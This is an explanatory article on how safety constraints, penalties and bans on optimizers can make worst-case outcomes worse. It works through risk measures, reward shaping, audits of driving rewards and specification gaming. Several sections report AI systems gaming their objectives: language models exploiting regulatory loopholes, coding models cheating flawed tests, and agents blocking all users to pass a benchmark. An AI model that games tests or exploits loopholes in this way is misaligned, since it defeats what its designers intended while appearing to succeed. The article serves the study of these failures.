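# When adding safety constraints to an optimizer makes worst-case outcomes worse

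## Optimizers, constraints and what counts as a worse worst case

Optimization is the search for the option that scores highest on some measure. It is used in machine learning, route planning, engineering design and investment management. A score seldom covers everything its designers care about, so they often add a safety constraint, which is a condition an option must meet to be allowed, whatever its score. The search then picks the highest-scoring option that meets the constraint. That option is often safer than the one it replaces, but sometimes it is stranger or more harmful, or it causes harm so rarely that nobody notices until the harm is very large. In those cases, a constraint meant to prevent bad outcomes makes the worst ones worse.

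### Optimizers, policies and rewards

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an explicit objective. A learning algorithm qualifies because it searches through possible settings of a model's parameters, and a planning program qualifies because it searches through plans. A bottle cap holds water in well but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. An investor who compares portfolios and buys the one with the best prospects is an optimizer in much the same sense, so results from finance bear on the safety of machines.

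Much of the evidence on safety constraints comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a loop. The agent takes an action, which changes the state of its environment, and receives a number called the reward. It uses the reward to adjust its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. For a simulated robot, the state might be the position and speed of every joint, and the reward the distance covered. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the reward might be a mark for a correct final answer. Today's reasoning models are based on reinforcement learning. The rewards of a whole run add up to its return, and training pushes towards the policy with the highest expected return. If a robot breaks a vase on its way and the reward leaves vases out,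 training doesn't take the breakage itself into account.

### Constraints and penalties

To give such damage weight, researchers attach a second number to each action, its cost. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out the standard form. The cost might be 1 whenever the agent enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, C(π) for its expected total cost and d for the limit that the designers set. The agent's task is then to

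maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that breaks the limit is out of the running, however high its return.

With a penalty, the designers instead subtract the cost from the score at some rate λ, and the optimizer maximizes R(π) − λC(π). Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the price of a violation, and an optimizer will violate the constraint when the gain exceeds that price. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty is usually the wrong tool for a non-negotiable requirement. A language model that should never produce an unsafe response may produce a few in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness, although nobody stated or approved that trade.

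Their mathematical example shows how badly a penalty can fail as a substitute for a constraint. The task is to minimize the loss cos x for x between 0 and π/2 (π here is the ordinary number, about 3.14), while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, where sin x equals ε. Replacing the constraint with a penalty means minimizing cos x + c·sin x, where c is the penalty weight. For every c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is as large as possible. For every c above 1, it is at x = 0, where sin x is zero but the loss is as large as possible. No value of c gives the constrained solution, and a tiny change in c around 1 can move the minimum from one end of the range to the other. This happens because the problem is not convex. In convex problems, where a straight line between two points on the curve never dips below it, the right penalty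 weight does recover the constrained solution, but the training of neural networks is rarely convex.

Many algorithms use the Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty weight λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the average is below. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that this adjustment depends only on the gap between the average cost and the limit. Two policies with the same average cost therefore receive the same correction, even if one spreads its cost evenly across runs and the other concentrates it in a few disastrous ones.

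Adding a constraint can only lower the best score an optimizer can attain or leave it unchanged, because the optimizer then chooses from among the options it already had. Sobel's lecture notes for an economics course divide the matter into cases. If the old best option meets the new constraint, nothing changes. If it doesn't, the optimizer must do worse unless another allowed option ties with the old best, and there may be no allowed option at all. A harm that the constraint does not measure may fall, stay level or rise without limit.

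### Four measures of harm

Harm usually varies from run to run, and designers must choose a single number to summarize the distribution. Their choice determines which options a constraint removes.

The mean is the average harm over all runs. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, it is the most common choice in safe reinforcement learning, partly because its mathematics is well developed.

Value at risk (VaR) is a measure from finance. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines it, for a chosen probability such as 95%, as the lowest amount that the loss will not exceed with that probability. If the 95% VaR is 3, harm exceeds 3 in at most one run in twenty. The VaR is the same whether harm in those runs reaches 4 or 4 million.

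Conditional value at risk (CVaR) fills that gap by averaging the harm in a chosen fraction of the worst runs, such as the worst tenth. It is also commonly called expected shortfall (*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, 2026). Tetteh and Fleming evaluate each policy over 100 runs and average the harm in the ten worst. In their example, a policy that causes no harm in 90 runs and a harm of 100 in each of the other ten has a mean of 10 and a CVaR of 100. When harm takes only a few distinct values, the edge of the worst tenth may fall within a block of runs with identical harm. Rockafellar and Uryasev set this complication aside in their first paper, but the later *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* handles it by counting just enough runs from the block to make up the tenth.

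The last of the four is the maximum, the largest harm that can occur. It is the literal worst case and the hardest to observe. If a policy does harm in 4% of its runs, a tester who runs it twenty times has a 44% chance of seeing no harm.

CVaR is never less than the mean or than VaR at the same level, and it never exceeds the maximum. A cap on CVaR therefore also caps the mean and VaR. A cap on the mean gives weaker protection. If harm is never negative, limiting the mean to d keeps the CVaR of the worst tenth of runs to at most 10 × d, since those runs cannot contain more harm than all the runs together, but it does not limit the maximum.

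Researchers therefore treat these limits as separate goals. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between never violating a safety limit, respecting it on average, keeping the chance of a violation small, and bounding the expected size of the violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that, with a well-chosen cost, a limit on the average can guarantee a limit on the probability of leaving a safe region, but the two problems are still not equivalent.

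### Three plans and five rules

In the following invented example, a constraint makes the worst case worse. An optimizer has three plans. Plan A earns 10 and does harm of 3 in every run. Plan B earns 9 and does no harm in 96% of runs, but does harm of 100 in the other 4%. Plan C earns 5 and never does harm.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Share of runs with harm | 100% | 4% | 0% |
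| Mean harm | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| VaR at 95% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 10% of runs | 3 | 40 | 0 |
| Maximum harm | 3 | 100 | 0 |

Without a constraint, the optimizer picks plan A. Suppose the designers dislike its steady harm and require that harm occur in at most 5% of runs. Plan A fails this requirement. Plan B meets it and earns more than C, so the optimizer picks B. The share of harmful runs drops from 100% to 4%, which will look like a success to anyone who counts incidents. But the maximum harm rises from 3 to 100, and the mean rises from 3 to 4.

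A cap of 10 on the CVaR of the worst tenth avoids this. In a typical hundred runs of B, four of the worst ten have harm of 100 and six have none, for an average of 40. The cap therefore rejects B and keeps A, but it still allows A's steady harm of 3. Designers who cannot accept that harm could cap the maximum at 2, and the optimizer would then choose C, at half the original score.

Penalties can fail in the same way. Suppose the designers apply a fixed penalty to every run in which any harm occurs. The optimizer stays with A if the penalty is below about 1.04, switches to B between 1.04 and 100 because B so rarely incurs the penalty, and moves to C only above 100. Almost the whole range of plausible penalties therefore leads to B, the plan with the catastrophic tail. A penalty on each unit of harm works better here, because the optimizer stays with A until the penalty reaches about 1.67 and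 then switches directly to C.

Limits on the mean can also make the worst case worse. If the harm in B's bad runs were 50 instead of 100, B's mean would be 2, below A's, and a limit of 2.5 on the mean would exclude A and admit B. Average harm would fall from 3 to 2, but the maximum would rise from 3 to 50 and the CVaR of the worst tenth from 3 to 20. Society might reasonably accept that trade if the harms were small delays and refuse it if they were deaths. Tightening a limit on the share of harmful runs may not solve the problem either. Cutting the permitted share from 5% to 3% would exclude B and leave C, but a real optimizer searches through millions of options, and one of them may well concentrate its harm in 2% of runs.

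### Backfire, displacement and the uncontrolled tail

The switch from A to B is a case of backfire because the optimizer's worst outcomes are worse with the constraint than without it. Showing backfire requires running the same optimizer, or solving it mathematically, with and without the constraint and comparing the worst outcomes. Basak and Shapiro made this comparison for a model investor in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001) and found that a cap on the probability of a loss made the losses in the worst states larger.

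Such a comparison can also show that the constraint helped. *RLVP* (2026) trained a small language model on computer tasks in two versions, one rewarded only for outcomes and one also penalized for harmful actions. The penalty cut harmful actions roughly sixfold, while task success was very low in both versions and did not differ significantly. The penalized version also took about three times as many productive actions, so it did not avoid harm by doing nothing. This is evidence against backfire in that setting, though a count of harmful actions is closer to an average than to a measure of the worst run.

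Displacement is a different failure, in which the measured harm falls while harm of another kind or in another setting rises. For example, a factory discharges 3 units of waste into a river. A regulator bans the discharge, and the factory switches to the cheapest lawful process, which releases 3 units into the air, where pollution isn't measured. River readings drop to zero, but total pollution is unchanged. If the new process released 8 units, the ban would also have backfired by increasing total pollution. It would still have done some good if the process released only 1. River readings would be zero in all three cases, so telling them apart requires a wider set of measurements, taken before and after the ban.

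In the third case, the uncontrolled tail, designers meet or tighten a constraint but the worst outcomes are still beyond a fixed acceptable level. Tetteh and Fleming found that, for standard algorithms built to limit average cost, the worst tenth of runs had costs 4.4 to 18.2 times the safety budget. Those figures compare the agents with a fixed budget, so they don't show whether the same agents would have done better or worse with no limit. If the acceptable level is 50, a constraint that lowers the worst outcome from 500 to 100 leaves the tail uncontrolled, but removing the constraint would still be a mistake.

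Many examples cited as proof of backfire are incomplete in this way. They describe a constrained agent doing something startling, or a tail far above its budget, but not what the same optimizer did before it was constrained. The label affects what designers should do next. Backfire is a reason to withdraw the constraint or replace it with one on a different measure of harm. Displacement is a reason to measure more before deciding, and an uncontrolled tail may only mean that a useful constraint is too weak.

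## Reward shaping: penalties that make circling or crashing the best choice

Designers often steer a learning agent with reward shaping, which adds rewards for actions that usually lead towards the goal and penalties for actions that usually lead to danger. This can speed up learning, because an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal may wander for a long time before it earns anything. But it also changes what the optimizer maximizes, so the best policy under the new reward may be one the designers didn't want.

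### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle, first to stay upright and then to reach a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). Randløv's Danish magazine article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (1998) describes the balancing task. At each time step, the agent received the bicycle's tilt, the speed and acceleration of the tilt, the angle of the handlebars and how fast they were turning. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over, and it fell about 500 times on average before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

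For the ride to the goal, the researchers added a reward for driving towards it but no penalty for driving away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their account, in which the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. On each lap it collected the reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

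Suppose the bonus is one point per meter and the goal is a kilometer away. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 meters brings the bicycle about 60 meters closer and then back to where it started, so each lap earns about 60 points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points plus whatever the goal is worth. Unless the goal is worth a great deal or time is short, circling for enough laps earns more.

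A safety penalty changes the reward in the same way as the bonus did, and the optimizer also adds up its effects over a whole run. The bonus wasn't a safety constraint, and nobody reported any harm from it, so this example isn't a case of backfire.

### Why the bonus cancels when it comes from a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions to a reward are harmless. The designers first give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which works rather like height on a hill. For each move from a state s to a state s′, they then add

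F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 8.1. Ng and his co-authors proved that a policy is best with this addition exactly when it is best without it. They also proved that any other kind of addition, apart from rescaling the whole reward, may lead to a worse policy in some environment, unless the designers know more about the environment they are working in.

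Potential-based shaping works because it gives no net reward for going around a closed loop when there is no discounting (γ = 1). If states A, B and C have potentials of 0, 3 and 6, moving from A to B adds 3, moving from B to C adds another 3, and returning from C to A subtracts 6. These cancel, as they would for any loop and any potentials, because each state's potential is added once and subtracted once. For the bicycle, the natural potential is the negative of its distance to the goal. The bicycle then loses the 60 points from the first half of a lap during the second half.

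In Klassen's example, an agent moves along a row of four positions towards a goal with a reward of 100, and each step within the row has a reward of −1. If the designers add 3 for every step forward, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. Going forward and back then gains 1 and leaves the goal available, so the agent always gains by delaying the finish once more. If the designers instead give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step back loses 4. Going forward and back then loses 2, the same as without the bonus.

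With discounting, the shaping rewards on a single loop no longer add up to exactly zero, but the theorem still holds. Over a path of N steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_N the last. If the path goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). This total is the same for every path from s₀, whether the agent circles, stands still or heads for the goal, so it can't affect which path is best.

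The guarantee covers only the best policy, not how quickly an agent will find it. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial estimates of each action's value already include the potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial estimates and the task's own rewards. A poorly chosen potential can waste training time, but it doesn't make a dangerous policy optimal. Ordinary shaping terms lack this guarantee. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, who trained a humanoid robot to walk in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, warn that naively formulated rewards can conflict with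 the desired behavior and produce erratic performance.

### What changes when a run can end

The cancellation is incomplete when a run stops after N steps. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains, and it depends on where the run stopped, which depends on what the agent did. This matters for safety because crashes usually end a run.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. The first gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 but has a potential of 10. From a starting state with zero potential, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second. The first ending therefore has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and discount factors in practice are almost always far higher. Setting the potential to zero in whatever state a run ends fixes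 this. That includes runs that end at a time limit, although the same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

A delivery robot might have a potential that rises as it gets closer to the customer's door. If a crash ends the run and the crash site keeps its potential, a robot that crashes one meter from the door keeps nearly all the shaping reward it has collected. If the potential at the crash is zero instead, the final step cancels all of that reward.

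### When crashing beats continuing

Potential-based shaping can't replace most safety penalties because it is designed to leave the best policy unchanged. If that policy takes the robot through a crowd, designers want a penalty that makes a different policy best, and they have to work out for themselves what the new best policy will be.

The sum is short. Suppose an agent has T steps left before it reaches its goal. It pays a charge c on each step, the goal is worth R, and a crash costs P and ends the run. Without discounting, continuing scores R − cT and crashing at once scores −P. Crashing is better when

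P < cT − R.

Suppose the delivery robot has T = 100, R = 50 and P = 40, and let c be the penalty for each step spent near people. At c = 0.1, continuing scores 50 − 10 = +40 and crashing scores −40, so the robot delivers its parcel. The designers then raise c to 1 to make the robot more careful around people. Continuing now scores 50 − 100 = −50 and crashing still scores −40, so the best policy is to crash immediately. The robot's behavior stays the same as c rises from 0.1 to just below 0.9, so designers who raise it in small steps and test each time would see no warning.

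In this model, a large penalty makes the outcome worse. The same optimizer completes its delivery with no penalty or a small one, but crashes with a large one, even as the number of steps near people falls from 100 to almost none.

Two other options could prevent the crash. If the robot can wait somewhere without people, waiting scores 0 and beats both alternatives, so the penalty produces a robot that does nothing. There may also be a longer, empty route that loses 30 points for extra time and scores 50 − 30 = 20. That route scores lower than the crowded one when the penalty is 0.1 and higher when it is 1, as the designers intended when they raised it. Crashing becomes the best choice only when every other option also loses many points, for example in a hall so crowded that the robot incurs the penalty even when standing still.

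Whether crashing is the best choice also depends on the length of the trip. With c = 1, R = 50 and P = 40, continuing is better than crashing when fewer than 90 steps remain. A robot trained under this reward would deliver normally on short routes and crash at the start of long ones, so tests on short routes would not reveal the problem.

For trips of 100 steps, any P above 50 makes crashing worse than continuing. For trips of 200 steps, P must exceed 150, so the crash penalty has to be set for the longest and most heavily penalized run the robot could face. The underlying problem is that crashing ends the per-step penalties, so the designers could also keep applying them after a crash for the steps the robot would have taken. The robot would then lose 40 + 100 = 140 by crashing, far more than the 50 it would lose by continuing.

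A third repair is a constant reward for every step on which the agent hasn't failed, commonly used in simulated walking robots and called an alive bonus. In the example, a bonus of 1 per step would cancel the per-step penalty and restore the score for continuing to +50. But if the bonus is larger than the penalty and reaching the goal ends the run, the robot scores higher by delaying the finish until time runs out. A constant bonus can change which behavior scores best because longer runs collect more of it. If all runs had the same length, it would add the same amount to every score.

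The calculation doesn't depend on people or robots, so any penalty that accumulates with each step can have this effect, including one for changing the environment.

### How large must the failure penalty be?

Real agents usually discount the future, and failure often comes some time after the mistake that made it unavoidable. Both mean that designers need a larger penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car driving too fast towards a pedestrian. The car hasn't hit anyone yet, but it will even if it brakes now. The paper calls such a state irrecoverable.

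They treat a failure as permanent. Once the agent enters an unsafe state it stays there and pays C on every later step, which is the second of the repairs above carried on forever. Let r_max and r_min be the largest and smallest rewards possible on an ordinary step, and let H* be the greatest number of steps between entering an irrecoverable state and failing. Then safe actions always score higher than unsafe ones if

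C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max.

The proof compares the highest return an agent could get after taking an unsafe action, which is r_max for H* steps and then −C at every step forever, with the lowest return it could get by staying safe, which is r_min forever. The condition makes the first total smaller than the second. If failure were immediate, so that H* = 0, the condition would reduce to C > −r_min, meaning that the penalty for each step after a crash must be larger than the largest penalty for a step without one.

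With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and at most ten steps to failure, the penalty C must exceed about 1.2 per step. For a more short-sighted agent, with a discount factor of 0.9, it must exceed about 4.7. If failure can take up to 50 steps for that agent, the minimum rises to about 387, because the agent discounts a penalty 50 steps away to about half a percent of its full value.

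The result assumes that the engineers can say which states are unsafe, though they needn't know which ones are irrecoverable. It also assumes that actions have no random effects, that failure follows an irrecoverable state within the known limit H*, and that the agent finds the best policy. For an agent that has to learn how its environment works, Thomas and colleagues extend the proof to a model that predicts a set of possible next states and always includes the true one. The agent then plans for the worst state in the set. The algorithm they tested uses the average prediction instead, because planning for the worst was too cautious and hampered exploration, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it.

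That program recalculates C after each run from the highest and lowest rewards so far. This helps guard against the delivery robot's problem, because if designers make another penalty ten times larger and the lowest reward falls, the failure penalty rises too. On simulated robots that had to run without falling over, or without touching the ground with their heads, the algorithm earned rewards comparable to those of several competing methods, with far fewer safety violations.

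Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, study a penalty p that the agent pays once, at the moment of failure. They prove that a finite threshold p* always exists, under assumptions much like those of Thomas and his co-authors. With any penalty above it, every best policy avoids failure wherever failure is avoidable, and is also the best of all the safe policies. In continuous time the threshold is

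p* = (Rτ − V_min)·e^(T_f/τ) − Rτ.

Here T_f is the longest time from the point of no return to the failure, and τ measures how far ahead the agent looks. R is the highest rate of reward available after the point of no return. V_min is the lowest score a safe agent can face from any state where failure is still avoidable. If failure is immediate and R is zero, p* is −V_min. For the delivery robot, without discounting, V_min is −50, so the threshold is again 50.

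Any penalty that a safe agent can't avoid lowers V_min, which raises the failure penalty needed to keep the agent from failing. Massiani and colleagues show the size of this effect on a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the target orbit, any failure penalty above zero was enough. They then replaced that reward with per-step penalties of 1 for moving fast and up to 1 for using the thruster. The failure penalty then had to be at least 136, although the penalties in a single step never totaled more than 2. A speed penalty is the kind of rule someone would add for safety. Rewards can also raise the required failure penalty. When the satellite received 1 per step for being near the target height, whatever its speed, the required failure penalty was 111, because the satellite could collect the reward while it was already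 bound to fail.

A delayed penalty also has to be larger. In another of their examples, a robot on a shelf gets a reward of −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and +1 per unit of time while falling off the near end. With a planning horizon of one time unit, the penalty threshold is about 4.4 if the fall takes one unit, 39 if it takes three and 295 if it takes five. Lengthening the horizon lowers the threshold at first, because the agent gives more weight to the penalty at the end of the fall. Beyond some point the threshold rises again, because the agent also gives more weight to the negative rewards it would get by staying on the shelf. If one bad state leads to another, they advise penalizing the earlier one.

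The theorem covers only a ban on failure. If designers would accept a small risk of failure, a penalty may not produce it. In one two-state example, the agent can stay safe and earn nothing or fail and earn a reward, and the designers want the probability of failure to be at most 10%. The best policy always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of failure scores the same, so an optimizer could choose any of them. The penalty on sin x in the previous section had the same problem.

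In many real environments, chance means that no policy can rule out failure entirely, and Massiani and his co-authors expect that penalizing failure would then make the resulting policies worse. They also leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network only approximates the value of each state, as it does in most current systems. *ROSARL* (2023) instead looks for the smallest penalty at which the best policy minimizes the probability of reaching an unsafe state, and its algorithm estimates that penalty during training. Methods that automatically adjust a penalty to keep average harm within a limit don't look for this threshold.

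Any penalty above the threshold works in theory, but a very large one can discourage an agent from exploring and make the numerical problem harder to solve. Designers are therefore tempted to choose a small penalty, and researchers on self-driving cars seem to have done so.

### The crash rates that published driving rewards would accept

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten closely, mostly by writing to the authors for missing details, and could calculate whole-trip scores for nine. Without training any cars, they asked what behavior each reward would produce if an optimizer maximized it perfectly.

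The first test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the second, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher score.

The second test finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. Suppose a successful 10-kilometer trip earns 100, staying parked earns 0, and a crash halfway through a trip earns −400. Four successful trips then offset one crash over a total of 45 kilometers, so driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 45 kilometers. To raise that threshold to a million kilometers, the designer would have to set the penalty at about 10 million.

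Knox and colleagues compared the results with estimates for human drivers in the United States. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as legally drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do. One of the nine came from a racing game, so it is hardly fair to judge it by the standards of public roads, but leaving it out doesn't change the conclusion.

These rewards penalize collisions far too lightly to ensure acceptable driving, which leaves the tail uncontrolled. The audit didn't rescore the trips with the penalties removed, so it gives no evidence that they made crashes more attractive. A car may also score well on a trip that ends in a crash because it collected rewards for progress along the way, even without the heavy penalties that led the delivery robot to crash.

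Other reward terms could also do harm. At least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded or penalized ways of driving, such as keeping to the center of the lane or not changing lanes, in addition to the results of driving. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give more room to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. None of the eight closely studied papers that shaped their rewards this way separated the shaping from the true goal or discussed whether it left the best policy unchanged. By contrast, the driving simulator highway-env keeps its reward as simple as possible, according to its *Rewards* documentation. It leaves out any term for the distance to the car in front, on the grounds that a well-trained driver will keep its distance anyway in case that car brakes.

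All eight teams that explained how they designed their rewards said they used trial and error, adjusting the terms until the trained car drove acceptably. This catches blatant failures, but only those the agent has already found. A designer who settles on a reward after short training runs and then trains for much longer gives the optimizer more time to find the crash that the reward favors.

An agent early in training crashes so often that, under a realistic crash penalty, its best option is not to drive, and then it won't learn. This is an argument for a lenient penalty. Knox and his co-authors accept that this happens, but suggest starting either with a policy that already drives reasonably well or with a small penalty that rises in stages to its true value as the car improves. Either way, by the end of training the reward would be higher for a parked car than for a crashed one.

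## Specification gaming: bans that are obeyed to the letter

Designers can ban a harmful behavior instead of penalizing it. No amount of reward can make up for breaking a ban, but the ban covers only the behavior its wording describes. In specification gaming, an optimizer satisfies the literal terms of its task without achieving what its designers intended.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains why one ban often leads to another. An optimizer chooses a behavior because it scores highest. If the designers ban that behavior without changing the scoring, allowed options with the same high-scoring features will still rank near the top. The optimizer then picks the best of them, which probably resembles the banned behavior and may do the same harm.

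The article imagines an AI whose score is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and organizes files. As it becomes more capable, its best plan is to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for that, so the plan switches to cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and the plan switches to a new drug that is not on any list. After further penalties, the AI plans to pay humans to administer the drugs, and then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary use. After one more penalty, it goes back to harmless chores, and the problem seems solved. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit, it finds a plan that no penalty covers, which is to alter people's brains to produce the opiates themselves.

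The argument applies only if the system searches for whatever achieves its goal, the options are too many and varied for anyone to check them all, and the designers cannot define exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe does not meet the second condition. A ban on the center square works because anyone can check that none of the other eight squares is a near copy of it.

The story doesn't show that the penalties backfired, because an equally capable AI without them might have chosen the brain alteration, or something as bad, much sooner. The penalties did remove the visible warnings while the programmers could still act, which was harmful if the programmers took the lack of warnings as proof of safety. But if the new behavior closely resembles the banned one, it is probably about as harmful. A ban makes the worst case worse only if the next-best option is more harmful than the banned one, as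 plan B was in the first section, and resemblance alone is no reason to expect that.

Arbital proposes letting the system use only the kinds of strategy its designers have approved, rather than any they haven't banned. This also excludes good strategies that nobody thought to approve. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that reasonable people won't build a system that maximizes something subject to a list of exceptions, because the design is so plainly doomed. An editor replies that the alternatives Christiano favors would probably turn out to maximize something too.

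Designers still patch rewards one exploit at a time. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can repair smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. When the reward required only that a known attack fail, agents inserted code that rejected every request, blocking legitimate users as well as the attack. *CyberChainBench* then also required past legitimate transactions to succeed.

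### Learning what the bans have in common

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, gives a simpler version in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. A cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its designers ban breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and they ban that too. Armstrong proposes that the robot treat the bans as examples and work out the general rule behind them. With enough varied bans, such as not vacuuming the cat and not using bleach on paintings, he hopes a system might even infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He leaves open whether this can work, and whether the system might learn to manipulate people instead.

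One reader supported the idea because neural networks tend to learn simple rules first, and "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". Another replied that this fails when the unwanted rule is the simpler one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, for example, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest rule that fits. A third pointed out that a child scolded for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking other vases is allowed. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes similar behavior in people, who take into account what their community considers wrong even when no contract mentions it, and argues that AI systems will need a technical equivalent. Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with his post.

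In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested the cycle of bans and workarounds. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to score well in simulations of real regulations, after removing the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Each time the model exploited a loophole, the system added a ban to the model's instructions, and plans that broke a ban received no reward. Across 32 simulations, the model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed.

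The researchers extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the simulations. Each simulation ended with 12 to 58 bans, and the model kept finding new loopholes. Many later plans used the same underlying mechanism as earlier ones but fitted the wording of the bans more closely. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the bans targeting the visible result instead of the mechanism. The bans still had some effect. In three of the five simulations, the highest score came within the first dozen rounds, and by the last round the pass rate was 0% in four simulations and 17% in the fifth.

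They also varied the size of the penalties from zero to 20 times the normal level. Larger penalties delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many the model eventually found. Because the comparison includes a version with no penalties, it is evidence that adding them doesn't greatly increase the number of loopholes. It doesn't measure how harmful the loopholes were.

The experiment also suggests that Armstrong's proposal works only if the system has an incentive to follow the general rule, even when it can work that rule out. The model could read every ban, but its training rewarded it for obeying the wording and not for respecting the purpose. When the same model was shown a growing list of bans without further training, it found only 43% of the historical loopholes.

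Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, measured how much cheating shifts to the remaining loopholes when designers close some of them. They trained a model to write programs, using automatic tests with three known weaknesses. Once about 40% of its answers were cheating, they trained copies of it, each with a different reward. After 60 more steps, copies with two weaknesses closed exploited the third in 49% to 61% of their answers. Those answers made up 85% to 91% of each copy's cheating, so the total was close to the 65% that the model reached with all three weaknesses open. Closing two weaknesses therefore moved most of the cheating to the third, with little or no reduction in the total.

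Rewarding answers for passing a complete set of tests worked much better, cutting cheating from 40% to 3%. But when the researchers restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, cheating climbed back to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

### Why unmentioned quantities go to extremes

A ban protects what it mentions, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves what can happen to everything else. In the paper's model, people value L attributes of the world, but the optimizer's score includes only J of them (J < L). More of any attribute is always better, and all of them draw on limited resources. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and the optimizer raises its score as high as it can.

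Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it and use the freed resources to raise the score, so the state wouldn't be final.

This need not be a bad outcome overall, but the second theorem identifies when it is. For any level of overall value, the achievable states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. If some omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete score eventually pushes overall value below any given level. This decline is not guaranteed when the set condition doesn't hold.

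Suppose two attributes x and y both start at zero and share a fixed budget, so that x + y can't exceed zero. Each contributes 1 − e^(−amount) to overall value, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The score includes only x. Moving one unit from y to x gains 0.63 from x and loses 1.72 from y. Moving five units gains 0.99 and loses 147. The gain stays below 1, but the loss can grow without limit unless y has a lower bound.

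Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, none can fall below zero, and the optimizer's score includes only revenue and engagement. If the optimizer reduces diversity and well-being equally, overall value first rises from 16 to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, so a designer who checked only the early results would think the system was succeeding. Overall value then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are about 7.07 each and the other two are zero.

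Adding a rule that well-being must stay at 7 raises the final overall value from 14.1 to 17.1, but it makes diversity fall sooner. When revenue and engagement have both reached 4, diversity is 4.4 with the rule and 5.8 without it. An optimizer that stopped there would have shifted harm from well-being to diversity. If it runs to the end, diversity falls to zero with or without the rule, so in this model protecting one omitted attribute can't lower the final level of another.

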